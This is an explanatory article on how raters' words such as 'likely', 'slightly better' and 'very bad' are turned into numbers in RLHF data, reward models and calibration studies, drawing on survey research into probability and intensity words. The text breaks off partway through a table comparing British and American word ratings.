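# Turning words such as "likely" and "very bad" into numbers in human feedback for AI

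## Where do words become numbers in human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a formula, such as how engaging a story is. Most people can still read two stories and pick the one they like better. The people who give these judgments, called raters, often answer in words: one response is "slightly better" than another, an answer is "very poor", a request is "potentially harmful". Training algorithms need numbers, so at some point a developer replaces each word with a number, and the algorithm receives only the number.

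The words come in two kinds. Intensity words, such as "very bad" or "slightly better", express how strong or how good something is. Probability words, such as "likely", express how probable something is; intelligence analysts call them words of estimative probability. Both kinds also appear without a human rater. Developers often use a language model as the rater, called an LLM judge, and language models use probability words when they report how sure they are of an answer.

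### One judgment from start to finish

Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect raters' preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The raters' words enter at the second step and influence the finished model only through that score.

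Companies publish little about how they collect this data. An exception is NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, whose 2025 release contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A rater reads a prompt, any earlier conversation, and two responses from different language models, then grades each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Next, the rater compares the two responses by picking one of six phrases, running from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse, and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. The six phrases carry the codes −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", carries the code −100, and Wang and colleagues discard any pair for which even one rater chose it.

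If a rater finds the second response clearly better, though not by a wide margin, and picks "Response 2 is better", the answer is stored as 2. Between two and four other raters judge the same pair independently. Wang and colleagues keep the three answers that agree most and discard the pair if those three lie more than 2 apart. Otherwise, they average the three and round to a whole number. Answers of 2, 2 and 1 average 1.67, so the pair is labelled 2. Answers of −1, 1 and 1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, a tie, even though the scale has no zero for raters to choose. Wang and colleagues publish the ties but leave them out of reward model training.

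The reward model then has to learn from the labels that remain. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters would choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 7 and 6 also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce these penalties.

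The basic formula cannot represent the difference between "slightly" better and "much" better. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to keep only the direction of the preference and drop its strength, though some developers, including Wang and colleagues, use variants of the formula that include strength.

### Grades, comparisons and probabilities

Raters' words become numbers when raters grade a single response, say how strongly they prefer one response to another, or say how likely something is.

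Lambert's example of a typical grading scale runs from 1 for "very poor" through "poor", "okay" and "good" to 5 for "excellent". Wang and colleagues use the same five numbers, but their human raters grade helpfulness from "not helpful" through "slightly", "partially" and "mostly" to "perfectly helpful". When they set up a language model to do the same grading, they described grade 2 as "borderline unhelpful" and grade 5 as "extremely helpful". A person's "slightly helpful" and a model's "borderline unhelpful" are therefore both recorded as 2.

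Researchers grade harm the same way. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of eight model releases, annotators gave more than 82,000 ratings on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". The definitions combine severity with duration. "Very harmful", for example, means significant harm with long-lasting consequences, so a severe harm that passes quickly has no obvious place on the scale.

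The best-known older scale for comparisons is the one Meta used for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Raters wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses, and marked the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure" (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). A rater who is certain that the responses are almost equal ticks the same last box as a rater who suspects a large difference but cannot tell which response is better. The stored answer therefore doesn't show whether the rater was making a statement about intensity or about probability.

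Lambert shows two other common layouts, which use symbols where Meta and NVIDIA use phrases. One has five points, with a tie in the middle. The other, from Anthropic's early work in 2022, has eight points, so it has no midpoint.

| Scale | Answer options | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | significantly better, better, slightly better, negligibly better/unsure | chosen and rejected response, plus one of four strengths |
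| HelpSteer3 (2025) | Response 1 much better, better, slightly better; Response 2 slightly better, better, much better | −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Five-point comparison | A>>B, A>B, tie, B>A, B>>A | 1 to 5 |
| Eight-point comparison (2022) | from A>>>B to B>>>A, with no tie | 1 to 8 |

In Lambert's version of the eight-point scale, only positions 1, 4, 5 and 8 have a symbol, so raters have to decide for themselves what a 2 or a 3 means. This ambiguity made little difference to training in that case, because the developers reduced all eight answers to a choice between A and B.

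Raters use probability words when they have to estimate harm or correctness. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a safety evaluation, three experts labelled prompts as "harmful", "potentially harmful" or "benign". A prompt counted as harmful if carrying it out would necessarily produce prohibited content, so "potentially harmful" presumably covers everything from a remote chance to a near certainty.

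Sometimes raters state no probabilities, and developers derive them afterwards from the raters' judgments. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, an early dialogue agent. Raters tried to make Sparrow break a given rule and then judged whether it had. To calculate how often Sparrow broke its rules, the developers dropped the "unsure" answers and reduced the rest to "break" or "follow". They also used the judgments to train a reward model that answered yes or no to whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and they read the model's output as a probability between 0 and 1.

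Language models also report confidence in their own answers. Some methods ask the model for a number. The training method in *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, has a model add a phrase such as "Confidence: 80%" to its answer. Other methods convert the hedges a model writes into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "I am not very sure", which a researcher's rule or a second model might convert to 0.3. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead converts numbers into words. It starts from a numerical estimate of the model's confidence and chooses a hedge to match, using the average numbers people assigned to 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite".

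Researchers test confidence reports by measuring calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model attaches "80%" to 100 answers and 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 60 are correct, it is overconfident. When the model uses words instead, researchers must first convert them to numbers. Suppose it wrote "likely" on 100 answers and 70 were correct. A researcher who codes "likely" as 0.7 will find perfect calibration, while one who codes it as 0.8 will find overconfidence. How people or models interpret a probability word is therefore a separate question from how much to trust the model that used it, a distinction that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) also draws.

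### Order without distance

Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, so differences and averages are meaningful. Finishing places in a race are an ordinal scale. We can tell from them who beat whom, but not whether the gaps were a second or an hour.

Rating words are ordinal. "Good" is above "okay" and "okay" is above "poor", but the two steps may not be equal. Once the words have codes from 1 to 5, people tend to treat them as an interval scale, as *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) observes of research on human-computer interaction.

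The numbers assigned to rating words can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A writes two responses that raters call "okay", while model B writes one they call "poor" and one they call "excellent". On the usual codes of 1 to 5, model A averages 3 and model B averages 3.5. But raters may feel that the biggest step is from "poor" to "okay", where a response becomes usable. Codes of 0, 1, 6, 8 and 10 would fit that feeling and keep the five words in the same order, but model A would then average 6 and model B 5.5.

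*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) argues more generally that averaging such ratings assumes the rater perceived every step as equal, which nobody can verify, and that the average can reverse the rater's true preference between two systems. The reversal above required a lopsided set of codes and two models that were already close. If the steps in raters' minds are roughly even, or one model is far ahead, the average will usually give the right winner. Only data from people can show how uneven the steps are.

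### Three sources of error

A label can mislead because raters mean different things by the same word, because the rating scale affects their answers, or because the number assigned to the word is arbitrary.

Even with careful instructions, raters can use the same phrases differently. Wang and colleagues matched their phrases to differences in helpfulness grades, with "slightly better" for 0 to 1 points, "better" for 1 to 2, and "much better" for 2 or more. Because these ranges overlap at their endpoints, two raters who see a difference of exactly one point can both follow the instructions and still choose different phrases.

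Whole groups of raters may also differ. The contractor Scale AI supplied the raters for the general, science and coding comparisons, and their labels cluster near −2 and 2. Another contractor, Translated, supplied the raters for the multilingual comparisons, and their labels cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors, deliberately or not, taught their raters to use stronger or more cautious words. They add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the two responses closer in quality. The published distributions cannot show which explanation is right, because the two contractors' raters worked on different prompts.

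A rating scale can change an answer even when everyone understands its words the same way. The HelpSteer3 scale has no option for a tie, and Wang and colleagues told raters who considered two responses equal to mark the shorter one as slightly better. Some "slightly better" ratings therefore mean "equally good, and shorter". On a five-point scale, the same raters could have marked a tie. A reward model trained on such a pair learns that the shorter response was better, although the rater thought the two were equally good.

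The third error arises after the raters have finished, when their answers are coded as numbers. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) points out that coding "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" as 1 to 5 is only one of infinitely many possible codings. Wang and colleagues used two for the same six phrases: −3 to 3 without a zero for people, and 1 to 6 for a language model acting as judge. In the first coding, the two "slightly better" answers are 2 apart, while every other step is 1. In the second, every step is 1. If two raters find Response 1 slightly better and a third finds Response 2 slightly better, their answers average −0.33 on the first coding, which rounds to a tie, and the pair of responses is dropped from training. On the second coding they average 3.33, which rounds to 3, the code for "Response 1 is slightly better", so the pair would stay in.

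*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), an evaluation of how vision-language models reason about engineering problems, depends even more heavily on numbers the researchers chose. Experts saw an automated grader's score from 0 to 10 and picked one of five phrases to express their agreement with it. The researchers gave each phrase an adjustment, with "About right" worth 0, and added it to the automated score to get a "human" score. They then measured how far the automated scores were from the human ones. Except in cases at the ends of the scale, that distance is just the average size of the adjustments, so halving every adjustment would halve the measured error even if the experts gave the same answers.

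These errors need different remedies. More raters per item will help with private differences in meaning, because generous and strict readings partly cancel, but they won't correct a scale that pushes everyone in the same direction. Arbitrary codes are the easiest to check, since anyone with the original answers can recode them and see whether the result holds. For a single rater, keeping only the direction of a preference makes the choice of codes irrelevant, because every coding that respects the order gives the same winner. But if the developer averages several raters' codes before taking the direction, the choice of codes can still change the result, as it did for the pair that was a tie on one coding and a win on the other.

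## What probability do people mean by "likely"?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned in an official estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office behind the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

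Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. This shook Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the Board members had worked over the text together without noticing that they disagreed. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, so the same thing might have happened before.

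Kent partly blamed the word "possible", which can cover everything that is neither certain nor ruled out, or mean only a low chance, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20%. Adding an adjective such as "serious" raises that low chance by an unspecified amount. Kent wanted to keep "possible" for cases where analysts cannot estimate the odds at all, and to give the other words fixed numerical meanings. Several organizations have since tried this approach.

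### Stable averages, scattered individuals

Researchers have since put Kent's question to thousands of people, usually by showing them a list of words and asking for a number from 0 to 100 for each. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combined 20 such studies covering 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Although the studies used different instructions and question formats, the group averages for most expressions varied only modestly. "Always" averaged 98% and "never" 1%.

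"Possible" was the exception. Some people place it near 0% and others near 50%, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, which uses Mosteller and Youtz's averages as its human benchmark. The overall average for "possible" is about 37%, which doesn't match how either group uses the word.

Other surveys also find that different groups give similar numbers. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986), physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same median values for 12 expressions. A 2019 University of Illinois survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, found a median of 70% for "likely", with the middle half of the answers between 65% and 75%. In *Words and numbers* (2024), 129 medical students and 68 journalism students chose a number from 0 to 10, and the median for "likely" was 8 in both groups. When the word appears without context,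 the median answer from a group of English speakers will probably be between 70% and 80%.

Individual answers vary much more. Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018), in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, surveyed about 1,700 members of the general public, showing them 23 words and phrases in random order. Collins (2018), in *How likely is "likely"?*, reports that the middle 90% of answers for "likely" ran from 55 to 90%. For "real possibility" they ran from 20 to 80%, the same range Kent found on his Board for "serious possibility". Even answers for "always" ran from 90 to 100%.

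These two findings are consistent. If the answers for "likely" follow a bell curve whose middle 90% runs from 55 to 90, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 11 points. Two people picked at random would then differ by about 12 points on average. The averages of two groups of 100 people would typically differ by only about 1 point, because high and low readings cancel out, while the averages of two groups of three would differ by about 7. A developer can therefore learn from a survey what "likely" means to a population, but not much about what it meant to the two or three raters who judged a particular answer.

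The apparent size of the disagreement also depends on how researchers count it. Ott, in *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted* (2021), surveyed 131 American-trained physicians on 27 terms, including "probably" and "unlikely" but not "likely". The most common answer for "probably" was 75%, and 83% of the physicians gave some other answer. Ott concludes that doctors misunderstand such words more than 90% of the time. That is too strong, because it counts a physician who answered 70% as disagreeing with one who answered 75%. The spread of answers for "possible" is better evidence of real confusion. They averaged 35% with a standard deviation of 23 points, so even a physician within one standard deviation of the average might have meant anything from 12% to 58%.

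Agreement also varies from word to word. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed readers and writers of intelligence for the CIA, who generally agreed on "probable" and some of its equivalents but disagreed about much of the rest. "Probable" was also consistent across the four medical surveys Ott compared, at 70 to 77%. People can agree less about words for how often something happens. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand such terms. The average for "rare" ranged from 7 to 21% across studies, and the average for "common" from 34 to 71%. Those gaps are too wide to come from chance differences between individuals, which suggests that the setting of the question matters as well.

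People tend to underestimate how much others' interpretations of a probability phrase differ from their own. Brun and Teigen (1988) asked medical doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges contained less than 65% of them. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994) set auditors a similar task with 23 phrases, and the auditors' 90% ranges contained only 56% of their colleagues' answers. The people who write instructions for raters probably make the same mistake, and so have little reason to define words that seem clear to them.

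### Rounding, order and contradictory answers

Most surveys collect only numbers, but the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski also collected comparisons in an online quiz that more than 5,000 people took (*CAPphrase*, 2026). Participants first saw ten pairs of phrases, such as "likely" and "probable", and picked the phrase in each pair that conveys the higher probability. The last pair repeated the first in reverse order. Participants then typed a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, shown in a different random order to each person.

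Before analyzing the numbers, Kucharski removed any that were more than four standard deviations from the average for the phrase. This removes answers from people who misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". It removes almost none of the disagreement over vaguer phrases such as "might happen", because their standard deviations are large.

The phrase that divided people most was "realistic possibility", which is similar to the one that had caused Kent's trouble. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski also reports that more than half of the numbers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. One participant in five rounded every answer. Among Ott's physicians and the Illinois students, 78% and 86% of answers, respectively, ended in 0 or 5. A scale with 101 possible answers therefore works more like one with 11 or 21. Someone who types 70 may mean 68 or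 73, so an analyst who treats the difference between 70 and 72 as meaningful is assuming more precision than most people intend.

Rounding can also hide the order in which people rank phrases. A participant may feel that "likely" is slightly stronger than "probable" and still type 70 for both. Asking them to choose the stronger phrase reveals the difference but not its size. Other participants contradict themselves, for example by choosing "likely" as the stronger phrase and later giving it 70 and "probable" 75. Because every participant did both tasks, Kucharski could check each person's choices against their numbers, which is impossible in a survey that collects only numbers.

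Comparisons can also be ambiguous. Participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" means a higher probability. Perhaps most people see no difference and pick at random, or perhaps half firmly rank one phrase higher and half the other. The repeated pair can help separate these explanations, because people who pick at random should reverse their answer about half the time, while people with a firm view should rarely do so.

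Participants gave very slightly higher numbers to phrases that came later in the list, after Kucharski allowed for the phrase itself and for people who answer high or low in general. Mosteller and Youtz had also found only small order effects in the older literature. TidyTuesday, a weekly data-analysis exercise, documents the data files in *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026). The files include the position at which each person saw each phrase, so other researchers can test for order effects.

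Nationality also made little difference. Kucharski estimated that Americans gave numbers about 1.03 times as high as British participants did, so a British 70 would correspond to an American 72. He doubts that such differences matter in practice, even when a sample this large makes them statistically significant. The participants chose to take a quiz about probability words, so they may be more comfortable with numbers than the average person. This makes the quiz a weak guide to the general public, but it also makes the participants' rounding, if anything, more surprising.

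### Drawing a word as a curve

A single number for "likely" leaves out the range of probabilities that the word can describe. Someone who answers 70% might also accept the word for 60% or 85%. Psychologists capture this range with a membership function, a curve that shows how well a word describes each probability on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, tested whether such curves reflect what people mean by the words. Participants looked at pairs of spinners, each with part of its area shaded to represent a probability, and judged how much better a given word described one than the other. From these judgments the researchers calculated a curve for each person and word. In a second task, participants saw one probability and judged which of two words described it better. The curves from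 the first task predicted the answers in the second, so they reflected more than how people respond to one kind of question.

The curves differed greatly between people, but each person's curve was stable. Collecting more labels from one rater averages out the variation if that rater reads "likely" as 85% one day and 60% the next, but it doesn't help if the rater always reads it as 85%. In that case, the developer has to find other raters or correct for this one.

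Comparing pairs of spinners takes a long time. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used a shortcut that needs only three numbers per word: the lowest probability it could stand for (L), the best one (B) and the highest (U). The curve is 0 at L, rises in a straight line to 1 at B, and falls in a straight line to 0 at U. For a probability p, the membership value m is

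m(p) = (p − L) / (B − L) if p lies between L and B

m(p) = (U − p) / (U − B) if p lies between B and U

and 0 everywhere else.

A rater might say that "likely" covers probabilities from 55% to 90% and fits 70% best. A probability of 60% is 5 points above the lower limit, and 70% is 15 points above it, so the membership value of 60% is 5/15, or 0.33. A probability of 80% is 10 points below the upper limit, and 70% is 20 points below it, so the membership value of 80% is 10/20, or 0.5. These values measure how well the word fits and are not probabilities, so 0.5 means that "likely" describes an 80% chance moderately well.

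Now add a second rater, who gives 40, 60 and 80. To get a curve for the group, Ho and colleagues average the individual curves at each probability:

| Probability | First rater (55, 70, 90) | Second rater (40, 60, 80) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average curve peaks at 70%, where it reaches only 0.75 because no probability fits the word perfectly for both raters. It also spans 40 to 90%, a wider range than either rater's own curve. A wide, low group curve can arise because each person uses the word loosely, or because each uses it precisely but means something different. The individual curves are needed to tell which is the case.

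Ho and colleagues collected lowest, best and highest values for "likely" from 352 Americans, and for "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "very likely" from similar numbers. They built a curve for each word from the group's answers, then assigned each part of the scale to the word whose curve was highest there. "Likely" was assigned 40 to 75%. The range started as low as 40% because the list had no phrase for the middle of the scale, such as "about even". A 42% chance had to be labelled "likely" or "unlikely", and "likely" fitted slightly better, so the result doesn't mean that people call a 40% chance likely. When the researchers gave Canadian intelligence analysts eight phrases, including "even chance", the range for "probably", which the analysts used almost interchangeably with "likely", was 50 to 80%. The range of a word depends partly on which other words are available, and the same should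 hold for a rater choosing from a short list of options.

### "Likely" and "unlikely" do not add up to 100

In Mosteller and Youtz's averages, the probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, although the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. So if "likely" means 70%, we can't assume that "unlikely" means 30%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* calculates this shortfall by adding the averages for a word and its opposite and comparing the total with 100%. The medians in the Illinois survey allow the same calculation.

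| Pair | Shortfall, Mosteller and Youtz | Shortfall, University of Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| likely / unlikely | 15 | 10 |
| probable / improbable | 16 | 20 |
| very likely / very unlikely | 7 | not asked |
| highly likely / highly unlikely | not calculated | 5 |
| probably / probably not | not calculated | 5 |
| certain / impossible | 2 | not asked |

The form of the negative seems to matter. In the Illinois survey, "probable" and "probably" both had a median of 70, but "probably not" had a median of 25 and "improbable" had a median of 10. "Probably not" was close to the 30 you get by subtracting 70 from 100, while "improbable" was much stronger.

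Mosteller and Youtz offer a rule of thumb that fits this pattern. "Very" halves a word's distance from the nearer end of the scale, and a negative prefix puts the word at half its original distance from the opposite end. If "likely" is 70, it is 30 points from 100, so "very likely" should be 85, "unlikely" 15, and "very unlikely" 7.5. "Likely" and "unlikely" then add up to 15 points less than 100, and "very likely" and "very unlikely" to 7.5 points less. The shortfalls in the table are 15 and 7. Mosteller and Youtz devised the rule to summarize these same averages, so the match is not independent evidence.

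On these figures, a 30% chance is too low to be "likely" and too high to be typical of "unlikely". If a developer codes "likely" as 0.7 and, for symmetry, "unlikely" as 0.3, then a rater who means 15% by "unlikely" will have every such answer recorded at twice the intended value. Reversing the question won't fix this, because "unlikely to be safe" and "likely to be harmful" can stand for different probabilities even when safe and harmful are the only two options.

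In some groups, the values for "likely" and "unlikely" do not fall short of 100% when added together. Among the medical and journalism students, the medians were 8 and 2 out of 10, which add up to exactly 10, though rounding to whole numbers could hide a gap of several percentage points. Among the Canadian intelligence analysts, the best-fitting values averaged 73 for "likely" and 37 for "unlikely", a total of 110. That sample had only about 30 people per phrase, and its average for "remote chance" was implausibly high at 28. A few analysts may have misread the rating grid, which would raise the averages for all the low-probability phrases. The larger and older body of data favors a shortfall, but a developer who needs its exact size would have to measure it on their own raters.

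### How context moves the number

All these surveys leave out most of the context a listener normally has. Eight percent of the physicians in Ott's survey objected to assigning numbers to the words, some because the words had no context. In real use, a probability word always describes a particular event or claim, which can change how people interpret the word.

The number people attach to a word depends partly on the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) had people interpret the same words in statements about common and uncommon events. They gave higher numbers for the common events, and the difference was larger for words that express a medium or high chance than for words that express a low one. A word's membership function covers a range of probabilities, which helps to explain this effect. If "likely" can mean anything from 55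 to 90%, a listener can sensibly use prior knowledge to choose a number in that range. "Rain is likely" will suggest a higher number in a wet month than in a dry one.

*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) studied how people read avalanche warnings in Scotland. "Likely" averaged 50% among 112 people who use the forecasts and 48% among 19 professional forecasters, about 20 points below the usual figure. The forecasters' answers ranged from 8 to 64%. Avalanches are rare on most slopes on most days, and this low base rate may explain the low averages. But the researchers asked these participants for frequencies instead of percentages, which could also have lowered the answers, and they didn't compare avalanches with a more common event.

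Context doesn't always have such a strong effect. Mosteller and Youtz call its effect mild in the studies they reviewed, and Ott cites a 1973 report for the US Army in which the surrounding sentence changed people's numbers by less than 2%. Changing the wording around a familiar kind of event probably matters less than switching from everyday events to rare ones.

Phrases that suggest similar probabilities can still influence people differently. Teigen and Brun (2003), in *Verbal probabilities*, distinguish positive phrases, such as "possible" and "probable", from negative ones, such as "not certain" and "doubtful". Positive phrases draw attention to the chance that something will happen, and negative phrases to the chance that it won't. People often give "possible" and "not certain" similar numbers, around 40 to 50%, but "possible" sounds encouraging and "not certain" sounds like a warning.

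In an experiment published in 1999, Teigen and Brun asked people whether a friend should try a costly new migraine treatment. About nine in ten of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help said yes, compared with about a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. Yet people who translated the two phrases into numbers gave similar values, roughly 30%. In the 2003 studies, people judged a positive phrase to have been more correct than a negative one if the event took place, even when the two seemed to convey the same probability.

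A phrase's slant is partly related to the probability it conveys. Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, used those functions to predict whether a phrase was positive or negative. Still, a developer who converts words into numbers loses whatever the slant added. If one rater writes that an answer is "possibly harmful" and another that it is "not certain to be harmful", both may be recorded as 0.4, even though the first rater meant to warn and the second to reassure.

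For safety ratings, the severity of the outcome may matter most. According to Andreadis and colleagues, Weber and Hilton (1990) studied severity by having 85 undergraduates put numbers on probability words applied to diseases and side effects, some of them life-threatening. Severity is hard to isolate in medical examples because serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones. A low number for "a likely brain tumor" could reflect how bad tumors are or how rare they are.

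Harris and Corner (2011) avoided this problem by changing how bad an event was without changing how common it seemed. In three studies, people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the event was severe. One plausible reason is that people lean toward a higher number because underestimating a serious danger does more harm than overestimating it. Another is that they may suspect the speaker is softening bad news and correct for it. That suspicion would be reasonable, since Andreadis and colleagues cite a study in which polite speakers generally conveyed lower risks than less polite ones.

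Harris and Corner studied people who read a word that somebody else had chosen. A rater judging whether an answer is "likely to cause harm" does the reverse, starting with their own estimate and deciding whether the word fits. Severity could then push the label in either direction, for example if the rater is judging one answer whose medical advice might cause mild nausea and another whose advice might cause serious poisoning.

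Severity might change what a rater means by "likely". Suppose a rater calls nausea likely if its chance is at least 60%, but calls poisoning likely only if its chance is at least 70%. If the rater thinks one answer has a 65% chance of causing nausea and another has a 65% chance of causing poisoning, the rater will mark only the first as likely to cause harm, even though the second is far more dangerous. Severity might instead change the rater's estimate of the chance. Suppose the rater uses a 60% threshold for both harms, and each actually has a 55% chance. If the thought of poisoning raises the rater's estimate for the second answer to 65%, the rater will mark only that answer as likely to cause harm.

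The consequences grow if the developer combines these labels with a separate severity grade. Suppose the developer codes "likely" as 0.7 and "not likely" as 0.3, grades nausea as 1 and poisoning as 5, and multiplies to estimate expected harm. Because both harms are equally probable, the second answer should score 5 times as high as the first. If the rater required a higher probability to call a severe harm "likely", and so applied the word only to nausea, the scores are 0.7 and 1.5, and the second answer looks only about twice as bad. If severity instead raised the rater's estimate of the probability, so that only poisoning was labeled "likely", the scores are 0.3 and 3.5. The second answer then looks almost 12 times as bad, because severity affects both the label and the grade.

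## How bad is "very bad"?

The severity grades in the last example also start as words, and assigning numbers to "bad" and "very bad" means assuming a distance between them. Psychologists have tried to measure such distances since the 1940s, usually by asking people to place words and phrases on a line from unfavorable to favorable.

### Adverbs as multipliers

In 1941, Mosier found that adding an adverb such as "very" or "extremely" to an adjective moved its rating away from the neutral point, toward the end it was already nearer, as Hersh and Caramazza recount in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language* (1976). Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed a rule for the size of the move: the adverb multiplies the value of the adjective. He developed the rule in *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959). As a formula,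 it is

x = c × s + K

Here x is the rating of the whole phrase, s is the adjective's distance from neutral (negative for unfavorable adjectives), c is the adverb's multiplier, and K is the neutral point on the rating scale. A multiplier above 1 strengthens the adjective, and one between 0 and 1 weakens it.

Cliff had people rate combinations of 10 adverbs and 15 adjectives, such as "extremely lovable". According to Hersh and Caramazza, the formula predicted the ratings extremely accurately, except that K shifted slightly from one adjective to another. The formula also explains why "unusually average" sounds odd. "Average" has a value near zero, so multiplying it by the adverb's value barely changes it.

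In a survey by the polling company YouGov, Britons scored words from 0 ("very negative") to 10 ("very positive"). *How good is "good"?* (Smith, 2018) reports scores of 5.09 for "average", 6.92 for "good", 2.60 for "bad" and 1.76 for "very bad". IFLScience, covering the same survey, gives 7.90 for "very good". If "average" marks the neutral point, "good" is 1.83 above it and "very good" is 2.81 above it, so "very" has a multiplier of 2.81/1.83, or 1.54. "Bad" is 2.49 below neutral, so the formula puts "very bad" 3.8 below it, at about 1.3, which is almost half a point lower than its actual score of 1.76.

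Moving the neutral point to 4.6 would make a single multiplier of 1.42 fit both phrases. But with only two phrases to fit, some neutral point will nearly always work, so this fit isn't evidence for the formula. The limits of the scale may also contribute to the mismatch, since nobody can answer below 0 or above 10. With either multiplier, "very excellent" would score about 11.

Cliff's rule was also never meant to cover every adverb. His 1955 memorandum defines the class of words the rule applies to as those that follow it, so a developer who invents a new label can't know in advance whether the rule will apply. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) describes some adverbs that don't follow it. Most of the adverbs in the paper changed the sentiment of a word only a little, and many strengthened some positive words while weakening others. "Certainly"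 made "important" more positive by 0.21 points and "hope" less positive by 0.31, which no single multiplier can do. This is a somewhat unfair test, because "certainly" is about confidence more than degree and "hope" isn't an adjective.

*Testing the multiplicative hypothesis of intensifiers* (Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh, 1995) found that the effects of intensifiers didn't follow the multiplication rule even when the same person saw several of them. When different people see different intensifiers, the effect often almost disappears. *Vacuity and competition in models of intensification* (Nouwen) calls this somewhat surprising, because it makes words like "very" seem meaningless. *Intensifiers and Hedges in Questionnaire Items and the Lexical Invisibility Hypothesis* (Low, 1996) discusses the related claim that people don't notice extreme intensifiers at all when answering most survey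 questions.

In *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, Bennett and Goodman (2015) offer a theory that would explain why the comparison matters. They propose that "very expensive" and "extremely expensive" have the same literal meaning, but that listeners read "extremely" as stronger because they assume a speaker would use a longer or rarer word only if the price was unusual. They asked 30 people to guess the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers described with 40 adverbs, and excluded one person who hadn't followed the directions. For adverbs of average rarity, each extra syllable went with a guessed price about 9% higher, and rarer adverbs also went with higher guesses. But length and rarity together accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in the logarithms of the guesses, far less than differences between people and between products. The theory may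 be right about the direction of the effect, but it can't be used to assign codes to labels.

Hersh and Caramazza raise the more basic objection that Cliff's formula gives each phrase a single point on the line, while a phrase such as "very small" covers a range with blurred edges. They asked people whether phrases like this applied to squares of different sizes, and described the answers with the same kind of membership function that psychologists later used for "likely". On this view, the spread of answers around an average is part of what the phrase means, so a developer who keeps only the average loses part of that meaning.

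### "Very bad" in Britain and America

YouGov also ran its survey in the United States, and the two sets of averages differ most for the harshest words. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages, as explained below.

| Word or phrase | Britain | United States | Americans who would have had to read the scale backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 9.16 | 8.75 | 5% |
| outstanding | 9.11 | 8.59 | 6% |
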